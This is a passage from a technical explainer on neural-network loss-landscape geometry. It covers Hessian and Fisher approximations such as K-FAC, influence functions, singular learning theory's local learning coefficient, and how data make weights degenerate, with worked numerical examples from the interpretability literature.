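with inputs x from the dataset and labels y sampled from the model's own predictions. A small change δ to the weights changes the output distribution by about ½δᵀFδ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Using the training labels instead of sampled ones gives a different matrix, the *empirical Fisher*, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) warns has less favourable properties.

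| Matrix | When it equals the Hessian of the training loss |
|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | The residual averages to zero, for example because every output is exactly right or the outputs are linear in the weights |
| Fisher | The Fisher equals the Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual is zero |

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, explain that the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices coincide when the loss is the negative log probability of the label and the outputs are the natural parameters of the predicted distribution. A language model trained with cross-entropy meets these conditions if we take its outputs to be the *logits*, the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities. Squared error also meets them, apart from a constant factor.

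*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) points out that the residual is guaranteed to vanish only if the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs is zero on each example. A minimum doesn't ensure this, because the gradient there is zero on average, while the errors on individual examples can still be large.

For squared error at a perfect fit, C is twice the identity matrix and the residual is zero, so

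H = 2·mean(JᵀJ).

The Hessian is therefore twice the Gram matrix of the output gradients. Hassibi and Stork remove the factor of 2 by putting one half in their loss. Bushnaq and colleagues omit it from their formula, which doesn't affect which eigenvalues are zero. A direction has zero curvature exactly when moving along it changes no output, to first order, on any input in the dataset.

Real networks rarely fit their data perfectly, but Bushnaq and colleagues propose a loss that measures the distance from the original network's outputs. The original weights reproduce those outputs exactly, so the Gram formula holds at those weights. If the loss uses KL divergence as the distance instead, the Hessian there is the Fisher matrix.

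### Splitting a layer's curvature into two small matrices

Martens and Grosse developed *K-FAC*, an easily computed approximation to the Fisher matrix, to speed up training. It also gives a simple explanation of why a weight direction is steep or flat.

Let a layer compute s = Wa from its input activations a. (Adding an entry that always equals 1 to a takes care of the biases.) If gᵢ is the derivative of the log probability with respect to sᵢ, its derivative with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher entry for two weights of the layer, Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ, is therefore

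E[gᵢaⱼ·gₖaₗ] = E[aⱼaₗ·gᵢgₖ].

K-FAC replaces this average of a product with a product of averages, E[aⱼaₗ]·E[gᵢgₖ]. The first factor is an entry of the activation Gram matrix A, and the second is an entry of the gradient Gram matrix S. In matrix form, the layer's curvature is approximately A ⊗ S, where the *Kronecker product* ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

For the first MLP matrix in a GPT-2 small layer, which has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the exact Fisher block has about 5.6 trillion entries. A and S together have about 10 million.

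The eigenvectors also factorise. If u is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue α, and v is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue σ, then changing W by a multiple of vuᵀ has curvature ασ. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, A has eigenvalues 4 and 0.01, and S has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. The four directions in its weight space have these curvatures:

| | Gradient eigenvalue 1 | Gradient eigenvalue 0.1 |
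|---|---|---|
| Activation eigenvalue 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Activation eigenvalue 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A step of 0.1 along the steepest direction raises the loss by 0.02, and the same step along the flattest raises it by 0.000005. The bottom row is flat because the weights there multiply activations that are small. The right-hand column is flatter than the left because the model's predictions are less sensitive to the weights' output. A direction can be flat for either reason or both.

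EigenDamage, a pruning method from 2019, uses this structure. It rotates a layer's weights into the basis of K-FAC's eigenvectors and prunes in that basis, where directions interact less than individual weights do. For the duplicate neurons, it would remove the inactive (1, −1) component from the outgoing weights (3, −2), leaving (0.5, 0.5).

### How well the two assumptions hold

K-FAC assumes that activations and gradients are independent enough to average separately. For a single weight with activation a and gradient g, suppose a² equals 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, and the same is true of g². Both averages are 1, so K-FAC gives the weight a curvature of 1. The true curvature is 2 if a and g are nonzero on the same inputs, and 0 if they are never nonzero together. In the second case, K-FAC misses a completely flat direction.

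It also assumes that different layers are independent, by setting every Fisher entry that links weights in different layers to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues use both assumptions to motivate their interaction basis, and cite Martens and Grosse for tests in small networks.

Those tests only partly support the assumptions. Martens and Grosse examined a tanh network with four hidden layers of 20 neurons, partly trained on shrunken images of digits. Averaging activations and gradients separately preserved the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix. The total error was 2,894, below an upper bound of 4,135 calculated from higher-order statistical dependence between activations and gradients. The bound would be zero if activations and gradients were jointly Gaussian, but Martens and Grosse knew of no reason to expect that.

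In this network, the inverse of the Fisher matrix was concentrated within layers and between neighbouring ones, but the Fisher matrix itself was not. The structure of the inverse is useful for training, because an optimiser needs the inverse. But finding flat directions confined to one layer requires the Fisher matrix itself to separate by layer.

A correction called *EK-FAC* removes part of the error caused by the first assumption. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one directly, instead of multiplying α by σ. In the example with a² and g², it would return the correct value of 2 or 0. But it can't correct the eigenvectors, so it still misses interactions between them.

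Hong and colleagues used the curvature to estimate how individual training examples affect the predictions of small tanh networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. They measured how much error each approximation of the curvature added, and better approximations consistently gave better estimates. Most of the error came from K-FAC's incorrect eigenvalues, which EK-FAC is designed to fix.

The evidence from language models is less favorable to the assumption that layers do not interact. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) multiplied the Hessian of Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers, by a random vector. They then repeated the calculation for each layer with the rest of the vector set to zero. If layers did not interact, both calculations would give the same result within a layer. The average relative error between the two was 0.94, and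 the cosine similarity was 0.31, where 1 would mean that the results pointed in the same direction.

This result is evidence against treating layers separately, with two qualifications. A random vector adds up the effects of the 27 other layers, so their combined effect can dominate even if each pair of layers interacts weakly. The test also used the full Hessian, which includes the residual that K-FAC discards. Hong and colleagues note that in ReLU networks this residual lies entirely in the blocks between different layers, so the Gauss-Newton matrix could be closer to block-diagonal by layer than the Hessian.

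A second test, on a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, gave an error of 1.21 and almost no similarity to the full result. Exact calculations seem unlikely to produce both numbers, because a layer's own contribution should leave some similarity if it is large enough to push the error well above 1. Numerical noise may be responsible.

### What measured spectra look like

In 2017 Levent Sagun and colleagues described the Hessian spectra of trained networks as a bulk of eigenvalues near zero with a few large outliers. By this description, the loss is sensitive to movement along a few directions in weight space and barely changes along most others.

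Researchers can estimate the Hessian's spectrum without computing the full matrix. Moving the weights slightly forwards and backwards along a vector and subtracting the two gradients gives the Hessian times that vector. The Lanczos algorithm uses a series of these products to estimate eigenvalues, starting with the most extreme. *HessFormer* (2025) applied the method to models with tens of billions of parameters, partly to check where the usual approximations fail.

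Granziol and Juarev's measurements of the small language model Pythia-160M again showed isolated outliers, which were clear with step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001. With steps of 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Using thirty times as much data hardly changed the spectrum.

They also produced a spectrum for an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, using 64-token sequences from WikiText. The spectrum contained large negative eigenvalues, which can't occur at a minimum, but the model need not have been at a minimum for that data even if training had converged. They used only ten Lanczos steps, which give at most ten eigenvalue estimates per starting vector, and called the plot "only indicative". Ten estimates can reveal extreme curvature but give little information about how many of the 120 billion directions are flat.

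Granziol and Juarev also cite work from 2025 that found power-law spectra in models with fewer than a billion parameters. In a power-law spectrum, eigenvalues shrink gradually without a gap, so the number of "important" directions depends on the chosen cutoff.

### Continual learning and influence functions

*Elastic weight consolidation* uses curvature to keep a network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. It adds a penalty proportional to Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² for each weight, where wᵢ* is the weight after the first task and Fᵢ is its diagonal Fisher entry. This makes weights that mattered for the old task harder to move. But the diagonal entries don't capture how a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another, so the method penalizes a move from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) in the two-weight network even though the function stays the same.

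*Influence functions* estimate how a model would change if a training example had more or less weight. The calculation multiplies the example's gradient by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which amplifies the gradient's components along flat directions. In the K-FAC example, the inverse multiplies the four components by 0.25, 2.5, 100 and 1,000. If any eigenvalue were zero, the matrix would have no inverse. Adding a *damping* constant λ to every eigenvalue avoids this and also limits how much the flattest directions contribute, more so when λ is larger. With λ = 0.1, the last two factors fall to about 9 and 10.

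*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applies EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, covering only the MLP weights and treating the layers as independent. The influence estimates were about as accurate as those of an older iterative method and much faster to compute, but the accuracy test used a simplified, local version of retraining. The researchers left open whether that version captures the effects of real training, and they expected it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

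EK-FAC was still in use in 2026. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) combines it with damping and compressed gradients, and *Under the Influence* (2026) includes it in a comparison of attribution methods. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that EK-FAC works less well for convolutional networks than for MLPs. Both kinds of curvature estimate available for large models are imperfect. EK-FAC gives a full set of directions but relies on doubtful assumptions about layers. Direct Hessian products don't need those assumptions, but at the largest scale they have resolved only a few extreme eigenvalues. These limitations also affect anyone who edits a language model along its low-curvature directions.

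### What curvature leaves out

Curvature is averaged over a dataset, so a direction with curvature 10 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest has the same average, 0.01, as a direction with curvature 0.01 on every input. The first direction could belong to a mechanism that the model rarely uses but that is essential on those few inputs.

K-FAC's ranking is also sensitive to rescaling, as curvature is. If the activation eigenvalue of 0.01 in the K-FAC example belongs to a single ReLU neuron, rescaling that neuron by a factor of 20 raises the eigenvalue to 4 and makes the two flattest directions as steep as the other two. Rescaling a neuron this way does not change saliency, but a general change of basis in an attention head can.

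Moving along a direction with zero curvature can still change the loss, which can mislead a pruning method. The duplicate neurons with outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5) and the two-weight network at (1, 1) have the same Hessian, with all four entries equal to 2, so Optimal Brain Surgeon predicts for both that deleting one weight will barely increase the loss if the other weight increases to compensate. This is right for the duplicate neurons, whose weights move to (0, 1) while the loss stays at zero. It is wrong for the two-weight network, because the weights move to (0, 2), where the output is always zero and the loss is 1.

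## Singular learning theory and the counting of effective parameters

Singular learning theory measures the volume of weights around a solution that have nearly the same loss. It doesn't rely on counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues, because a zero eigenvalue doesn't guarantee a direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss. The statistician Sumio Watanabe set out the theory in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) for models in which different weights can give the same predictions.

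### Volume near a minimum

Take a minimum and a small region around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in that region whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The volume shrinks as ε does, and the *learning coefficient* λ is the exponent in

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ.

A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the solution is more degenerate. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) describe λ in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved.

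The table works out four cases, with every weight between −1 and 1 and the minimum at zero.

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | Rank of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 (the loss ignores w) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2ε^(1/2)·(2 + log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 0 |

The loss w² is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. For the loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). If the loss doesn't depend on w, the length doesn't shrink as ε decreases.

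The two-weight network would have the loss w₁²w₂² if its task were to output zero. Either weight can take any value while the other is zero, but moving both away from zero raises the loss, so the two flat directions can't be combined. The low-loss region is a cross with arms along the two axes. Once w₁ is larger than √ε, w₂ can range from −√ε/w₁ to √ε/w₁, and adding up these widths gives the volume a logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.0001 the volume is about 0.22, compared with 0.04 for a loss of w₁² that ignores w₂. But a logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/ε, so λ is 1/2 in both cases. The general formula therefore has an extra factor of log(1/ε)^(m−1), where m, the *multiplicity*, is 2 for the cross and 1 for the other cases in the table.

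Half the rank of the Hessian gives the right λ for w² and for the ignored weight, but it wrongly gives zero for w⁴ and w₁²w₂², as if the data did not constrain those weights.

For more complicated losses, Watanabe used a theorem from algebraic geometry that guarantees a change of coordinates turning the loss near a minimum into a product of even powers, up to a factor that doesn't affect the exponent. If each coordinate appears with power 2kᵢ and the change doesn't distort volume, λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2kᵢ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. The change usually does distort volume, which can change λ. For example, polar coordinates turn w₁² + w₂² into r², which would give λ = 1/2 if volume were undistorted, but a thin ring at radius r has an area proportional to r, which raises λ to 1.

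If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, λ = d/2, so 2λ can serve as an effective number of parameters. The region where the loss is below a small ε has a tenth of the volume for 100w² that it has for w², but the exponent λ is the same, so λ doesn't measure curvature. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave λ unchanged, so rescaling the weights can't affect it. Every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 has λ = 1/2, or one effective parameter.

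The duplicate neurons also have λ = 1/2, although their solutions form a straight line and those of the two-weight network form a curve. Because λ doesn't depend on this difference, computing it would not have corrected Optimal Brain Surgeon's mistake.

### The free-energy formula

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one setting of the weights. It gives each setting a probability proportional to its prior probability φ(w) times the probability of the data. With n examples and an average loss of Lₙ, a region of weight space gets a share proportional to

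Z = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

The *free energy* is −log Z, so the region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. Near a minimum w*, Watanabe's formula is

free energy ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n.

Both terms follow from the volume argument. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral. The remaining weights occupy a volume of about n^(−λ), and the integrand there is about exp(−nLₙ(w*)). Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the formula, apart from smaller terms.

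The loss term grows faster with n than the λ term, so a Bayesian learner should prefer simple solutions when data are scarce and switch to more accurate ones as n grows. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A but a λ 10 higher. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 10·log n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. With the smaller terms ignored, the odds are about 19,000 to 1 in favour of A at 8,000 examples and 2,700 to 1 in favour of B at 10,000. The theory also predicts how well Bayesian learning generalises. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, its expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n.

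Researchers disagree about how far singular learning theory carries over to gradient descent, which follows a single path from its starting weights instead of weighting regions by volume. Joar Skalse argued in a 2023 forum post, *My criticism of singular learning theory*, that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A low λ means that a solution takes up a lot of weight space, which helps on new data only if such solutions also tend to be right.

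There is some evidence connecting Bayesian inference to ordinary training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments on small autoencoders, in which Bayesian inference and stochastic gradient descent both made rapid transitions between solutions. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR10 dataset. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimate of λ and higher test accuracy. This shows that training settings influence degeneracy, but not that gradient descent follows the free-energy formula. Hoogland and colleagues say the link between the Bayesian process and stages in ordinary training is not yet understood.

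### Estimating the local coefficient

Watanabe's original coefficient describes a model's whole weight space. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) of Lau and colleagues applies the same definition to a neighbourhood of one trained network. Nobody can measure volumes directly in millions of dimensions, so they adapted a method that Watanabe published in 2013, which estimates the free energy from the average loss of randomly sampled weights. It has four steps:

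1. Record the loss Lₙ(w*) of the trained weights w* on n examples.
2. Set up a probability distribution over weights, proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The first term favours low loss, with β = 1/log n, and the second keeps the weights close to w*.
3. Sample from it with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the gradient on a small batch, pulls them back towards w* and adds random noise.
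4. Average the loss over the samples, subtract Lₙ(w*) and multiply by nβ.

If the pull towards w* is negligible, the average loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives the expected values, 1/2 and 1/4.

In deep linear networks, where the exact coefficients are known, the estimates matched them in models with up to 100 million weights. For transformers, the true values are unknown. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) say they can't guarantee that the estimates are accurate, but expect them to rank attention heads correctly.

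The theory assumes that w* is a minimum, which is rarely true during training. If it isn't, the samples can have lower losses than the starting point, and the estimate can even be negative. The sampler also needs tuning. Hoogland and colleagues found that the estimates explode if the gradient term is too large and don't converge if the steps are too small. If γ is too small, the samples move to a better solution elsewhere. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. Hoogland and colleagues also replaced nβ = n/log n with the much smaller m/log m, where m is the batch size, because for large n the gradient term overwhelms the noise. The size of the region matters even in theory. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients in it, so a region that is too large can include a more degenerate solution nearby.

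A less obvious problem is that the pull towards w* brings curvature back in. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that in a quadratic landscape, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate, instead of a full 1/2. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for a small transformer. With these settings, the two-weight network would get an estimate of about 0.14 at (1, 1) and 0.48 at (10, 0.1), although λ is 1/2 at both points. The exact coefficient is invariant under rescaling, but the estimate is only approximately so, and only when the pull is weak compared with the curvature.

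### Stages in training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. They smoothed the resulting curve and treated its plateaus as boundaries between stages, then looked for changes in the model within each stage.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
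| 900–6,500 | It learned common longer sequences and began to use token positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and predictions late in the context improved |
| After 17,000 | They found no major change |

An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds. The last stage was less consistent and split into further stages in three of the five runs.

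Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear function from examples in its input. The transformer's learning coefficient fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while many of its normalisation weights went to zero. In the usual free-energy account, the coefficient rises as the loss falls. A fall in the coefficient at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they say that a full theoretical account is still missing.

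In this second model, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian missed three of the four stage boundaries. That doesn't prove that fourth-order flatness matters, because a few steep directions dominate both statistics. A count of eigenvalues above some cutoff might have found the same boundaries.

The word "drives" in the title is stronger than the evidence. The experiments show that changes in degeneracy coincide with changes in the model, and the discussion leaves the question of a causal link to future work. The boundaries also depend on how much one smooths the curve and on measuring training time on a logarithmic scale.

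### Coefficients for single attention heads

Wang and colleagues refined the coefficient, again in a two-layer attention-only model. They let only one head's weights vary to get a coefficient for that head. They also measured the loss on a different dataset, such as computer code, to see what kind of data the head was tuned to.

The curves for the 16 heads were similar early in training and then diverged. Clustering the curves grouped heads of the same type together, including induction heads, previous-token heads and heads that memorise *multigrams* (common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps). In the second layer, heads that followed simple rules had lower coefficients, and heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more multigrams. Clustering the heads confidently required the curves from the whole of training, not just their final values.

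The two induction heads ended training with almost identical coefficients. But when measured on code, one had a clearly higher coefficient, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it had specialised in patterns common in code. They checked this by removing each head in turn. The examples on which performance dropped most without that head involved more punctuation and syntax.

Changing the data also led Wang and colleagues to a circuit that nobody had described before. They measured each head's coefficient on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only simple multigrams. The coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads fell late in training, although these heads still helped to predict multigrams. They suspected that the heads had begun to pass information to the second layer. To test this, they altered only the signal from these heads to a second-layer bracket-matching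 head. The loss on nested brackets increased at about the expected point in training, which supported their explanation.

However, the coefficients of separate parts don't add up to the coefficient of the whole. The table shows this for two parts with one weight each, u and v, near zero. Most of the examples come from Ji and colleagues.

| Loss | λ if only u moves | λ if only v moves | λ if both move |
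|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (v + u²)² | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u²v² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last row describes a part with a backup. If a network outputs a + b − ab and starts from a = b = 1, setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes the output to 0. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², which stays at zero when only one weight changes, so each weight looks completely unused when examined alone.

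### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measured how a head's loss landscape responds to a small shift in the data, such as adding more code or legal text. They call this response a *susceptibility*. For a head C and a token y in context x, it is

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L],

where φ_C is the rise in overall loss when only C's weights move, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, and L is the average loss. The covariance is over weights sampled near the trained ones, so one set of samples can give susceptibilities for many tokens.

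Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before interpreting the sign. A negative value then means changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to raise the loss on this token, which suggests the head helps predict it. A positive value suggests the head suppresses it.

They calculated these values for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets in a model with 3 million weights, then applied PCA to each layer's eight heads. According to their summary, this separated the induction circuit from the multigram heads. The first component explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second. The second layer's heads therefore had almost perfectly correlated responses, apart from sign, and any finer differences between them must lie in the remaining 0.86%. Such a small remainder can still be informative, but it makes the separation more dependent on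 accurate sampling.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) groups tokens, rather than heads, by their susceptibilities. In Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, it identifies 510 interpretable clusters. About half match features found by *sparse autoencoders*, networks trained to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. The clusters remain coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Ji and colleagues cite other 2026 work that applied coefficients and susceptibilities to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model.

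### Degeneracy as a signal

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to remove degeneracy, whereas researchers working on refined coefficients and susceptibilities, many of them at the research organisation Timaeus, want to measure it. Wang and colleagues argue that structure in the data, the geometry of the loss, the course of training and the network's internal computation correspond to each other. If so, a change in degeneracy can show that a structure has formed in a network before anyone knows what it is. Identifying it still takes other methods, as it did for the multigram circuit.

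Ji and colleagues tested this correspondence on the task of closing nested brackets correctly, using 154 training checkpoints of Pythia-1B. They first intervened on the model to identify a circuit of 26 components, out of 144 attention heads and MLPs, and then compared the circuit with the geometry. Ordinary SGLD was unsuitable because it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions. Pulling the weights back strongly enough to prevent this produced samples that no longer depended on the loss. They therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions barely changed.

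In that region, degeneracy beyond curvature had almost no effect on the estimate. Fourth-order terms typically changed it by about 0.03%, so the estimate was effectively a count of Fisher eigenvalues above a cutoff. The eigenvalues had no gap that would give a natural cutoff, and lowering the cutoff a hundredfold raised the count about sixteenfold. At this scale, the effective number of parameters therefore depends on the chosen tolerance, which Bushnaq and colleagues include in their definition.

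Changes in the sum of a component's Fisher eigenvalues had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that component. The correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced the component's own removal effect with the median across the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend shared by all components. The eigenvalue count was more specific to each component, but it hardly tracked the growing importance of components in the circuit (a correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the rest). Once a circuit component had formed, its effect grew along directions that the data already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

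The LLC estimates ranked components better at the end of training, when their correlation with the effects of removing those components was 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit.

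## The 2024 account of how data make weights degenerate

In 2024 Bushnaq and colleagues described three ways in which data can make weights degenerate, beyond the exact symmetries, and proposed a count of the weights that still matter. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Apollo Research's summary of the project, gives two reasons for starting from the loss landscape. The first is that training lowers the loss, so the landscape must determine which features a network learns. The second is that researchers have linked broad low-loss regions to generalisation, which an explanation of a network should account for.

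### Counting the weights that matter

Twice the learning coefficient gives an effective number of parameters, but Bushnaq and colleagues had three objections to using it directly on a trained network. First, it treats different functions as equivalent if they have the same average loss. Second, it is well defined only at a minimum, and researchers often want to interpret networks that haven't reached one. Third, it describes the limit of infinite data, where only exact degeneracy counts, whereas a network trained for a finite time implements an algorithm plus some noise. They give the example of a transformer trained on modular addition, whose loss improves when certain parts are deleted. If two such networks behave identically after those parts are deleted, Bushnaq and colleagues would like to treat the original networks as the same.

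The *behavioural loss* deals with the first two objections. If θ* stands for the trained weights and f for the network's outputs, it is

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²,

summed over the n inputs in the training set. Nobody trains on this loss. It is zero at θ*, which is therefore always a minimum, and any other weights with zero loss give the same outputs on all n inputs. For a language model, KL divergence may be a better distance than squared error.

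The behavioural loss can have a lower learning coefficient than the training loss, although Bushnaq and colleagues say it never does. They argue that matching every output is stricter than matching the average loss, but the coefficient also depends on how fast the loss rises away from the minimum. Suppose a network with one weight outputs w² on every input and the target is −1. The best weight is 0, and near it the training loss (w² + 1)² exceeds its minimum by about 2w², which gives a coefficient of 1/2. The behavioural loss is w⁴, which gives a coefficient of 1/4.

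For the third objection, they stop taking the limit. With V(ε) as the volume of weights whose loss is below ε, the learning coefficient at tolerance ε is

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

which is the slope of log V against log ε at that point. The *effective parameter count* is twice this slope for the behavioural loss, N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε).

Their example is the loss L = c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴, so the behaviour changes around ε ≈ c⁴. Well below that, the quadratic term dominates, the volume is about 2ε^½/c, and λ(ε) is 1/2. Well above it, the quartic term dominates, the volume is about 2ε^¼, and λ(ε) is 1/4. (The paper prints c^¼ for the crossover and 2ε^½/c² for the small-ε volume, and neither is right.) Solving for w exactly gives

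λ(ε) = ¼ · (1 + 1/√(1 + 4ε/c⁴)).

With c = 0.1, the crossover is at 10⁻⁴:

| Tolerance ε | Volume | λ(ε) | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.157 | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 10⁻² | 0.617 | 0.262 | 0.52 |

With n examples, a Bayesian learner's tolerance is about 1/n, so it would need something like 10,000 examples before the quadratic term mattered.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the choice of ε should depend on the question. With several models trained on the same task from different random seeds, for example, ε could be about as large as the variance between them.

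The count also depends on how far the weights may move. For a loss of 0.0001w², the slope is 1/2 at every tolerance if w can take any value. If w must stay between −1 and 1, the slope drops to zero once ε exceeds 0.0001, because every allowed value of w then gives a loss within the tolerance. Widening the range tenfold raises that threshold a hundredfold. Rescaling a neuron changes the size of its weights relative to a fixed range, so the count at a finite tolerance is invariant only if the range is rescaled too.

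They conjecture that a description of the network with nothing arbitrary left in it, accurate up to ε, would need N_eff(ε) parameters.

### Activations that span too few dimensions

Let a be a layer's activations, and let p = Wa be the next layer's *preactivations*, its values before the nonlinearity. As in K-FAC, the gradient of an output f with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is a product, aⱼ · ∂f/∂pᵢ. If the activations or the Jacobians ∂f/∂p are linearly dependent across the dataset, these gradients are too, and the Hessian of the behavioural loss has zero eigenvalues.

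Suppose the activations satisfy c₁a₁ + … + c_d·a_d = 0 on every input in the dataset. Adding any multiple of (c₁, …, c_d) to a row of W leaves Wa unchanged. Each row can move separately, so one such relation creates as many free directions as the next layer has units. The weights can move any distance along them. If 768 activations span only 700 dimensions and feed 3,072 units, there are

68 × 3,072 = 208,896

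free directions, or about 9% of the matrix's weights. Twelve matrices like this would have about 2.5 million, roughly twice the number that GPT-2 small gets from its attention symmetries.

In practice the dependence is approximate. If the root-mean-square activation along a direction is s, a change of Δ in a weight applied to this direction changes the loss by roughly s²Δ². The loss therefore stays within the tolerance ε as long as Δ is below about √ε/s. Bushnaq and colleagues subtract a direction's weights from the effective count when s is less than √ε, which means the weights can change by about 1 or more. Their rule implicitly takes 1 as the range in which weights may move.

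Transformers with LayerNorm do have one exact relation among their activations. Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, its output along one direction is the same for every token, even after the gains and shifts. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) tested a fine-tuned version of the vision transformer DINOv2 and found a standard deviation of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ along this direction, which is zero up to rounding error. Changing the next layer's weights along this direction only adds a constant to the preactivations, which that layer's biases can cancel. This relation comes from the architecture and holds on all inputs, so it isn't evidence that training produces dependent activations.

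The evidence that training does so in language models is mixed. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million activation vectors from each part of Llama-3.1-8B they examined. They measured *effective rank*, which equals the number of dimensions when all singular values are the same and falls as they become more unequal. It was about 60% of the maximum for attention outputs and 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Restoring 39.1% of the dimensions of a middle layer's attention output achieved 99% of the reduction in loss that came from restoring the whole output.

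The result for attention outputs has limited relevance because the model adds these outputs to the residual stream before another weight matrix acts on them, and recovering 99% of the loss from the residual stream took 96.9% of its dimensions. Only about 127 of the 4,096 dimensions were unnecessary, and even that figure depends on a loose 1% tolerance. The attention result does suggest that one could delete the weights that write to the other 61% of attention output dimensions with little damage. But the model might be sensitive to larger values in those dimensions, so increasing the weights could still change the loss.

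*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that queries, keys and values have a low stable rank in every layer of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so one large value can make it small even if the matrix has full rank. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 2 but a rank of 100.

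### Jacobians that span too few dimensions

The outputs can also be insensitive to some combination of preactivations. Suppose there are numbers vᵢ, not all zero, such that Σᵢ vᵢ·∂f/∂pᵢ = 0 for every output on every input in the dataset. Then changing W by vuᵀ, for any vector u with one entry per activation, has no first-order effect on the outputs. Each such relation gives one zero eigenvalue of the Hessian for every activation that W multiplies.

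If the Jacobians for the 3,072 units spanned only 3,000 dimensions, the matrix would have 72 × 768 = 55,296 flat directions from this source. Of these, 68 × 72 = 4,896 are already among the 208,896 from dependent activations, so the total would be 259,296.

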